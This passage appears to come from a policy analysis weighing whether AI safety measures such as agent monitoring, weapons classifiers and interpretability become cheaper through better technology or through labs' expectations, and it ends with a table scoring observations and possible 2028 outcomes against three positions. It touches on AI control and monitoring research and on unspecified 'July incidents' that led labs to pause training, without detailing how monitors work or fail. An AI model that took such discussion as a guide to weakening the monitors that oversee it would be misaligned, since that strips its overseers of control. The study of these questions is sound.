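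The study is also weaker evidence against the technology view than it may seem. It compares each contribution with the best models of its own time, but a model that was behind the frontier in 2025 could do far more than most models of 2021. Safety research may therefore need capable models without needing the most capable ones. The results offer some support for this. Before 2023, 88 percent of contributions needed no model or only one behind the frontier. In 2023 the share dropped to 61.3 percent, perhaps because capable chat models had become available, and it has changed little since. The study also does not measure cost. A lab might need a great deal of compute to make a monitoring method work on a large model, even if a researcher invented it on a small one.

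The differences between subjects are the most useful result for testing the effect of expectations. Control and monitoring had the largest share of work that needed a frontier model, at 8.9 percent, and the July incidents made people expect to need this kind of work. If monitoring becomes cheaper by 2028, growing capability will therefore be a serious alternative explanation. Interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, would make a cleaner test, because 86.5 percent of interpretability work needed no frontier model and got no material help from one. If a law made labs expect to need interpretability tools, and the cost of those tools then fell much faster than before, capability would be a less convincing explanation.

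### Observations and the three positions

The table compares the main observations with the three positions. The last three rows are possible results for July 2028, measured at equal protection. They are based on the assumption that better models help agent monitoring and the unexposed safeguards about equally.

| Observation | Options are fixed | Only technology moves them | Expectations move them | Does it discriminate? |
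|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the July incidents, labs paused training and moved compute to safety | Fits | Fits | Fits | No |
| Anthropic delayed its next model after the accord | Fits | Fits | Fits | No |
| Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast from October 2025 | Fits | Fits | Fits | No, but it could explain a later fall in costs |
| Stronger models helped with about a third of published safety work | Counts slightly against | Fits | Fits | Weakly, against fixed options |
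| Weapons classifiers came to need 96.5 percent less compute, with protection probably no worse | Counts against | Fits | Fits | Yes, against fixed options |
| Anthropic says its own policy spurred it to develop better classifiers | Counts against | Fits only if they would have improved as much anyway | Fits | Weakly, in favour of expectations |
| *Possible:* agent monitoring becomes cheaper much faster than unexposed safeguards | Counts against | Counts against | Fits | Yes, in favour of expectations |
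| *Possible:* both become cheaper at the same rate | Counts against | Fits | Counts against | Yes, in favour of technology alone |
| *Possible:* neither becomes cheaper | Fits | Fits only if the effects of better models cancel out | Counts against | Yes, mainly against expectations |
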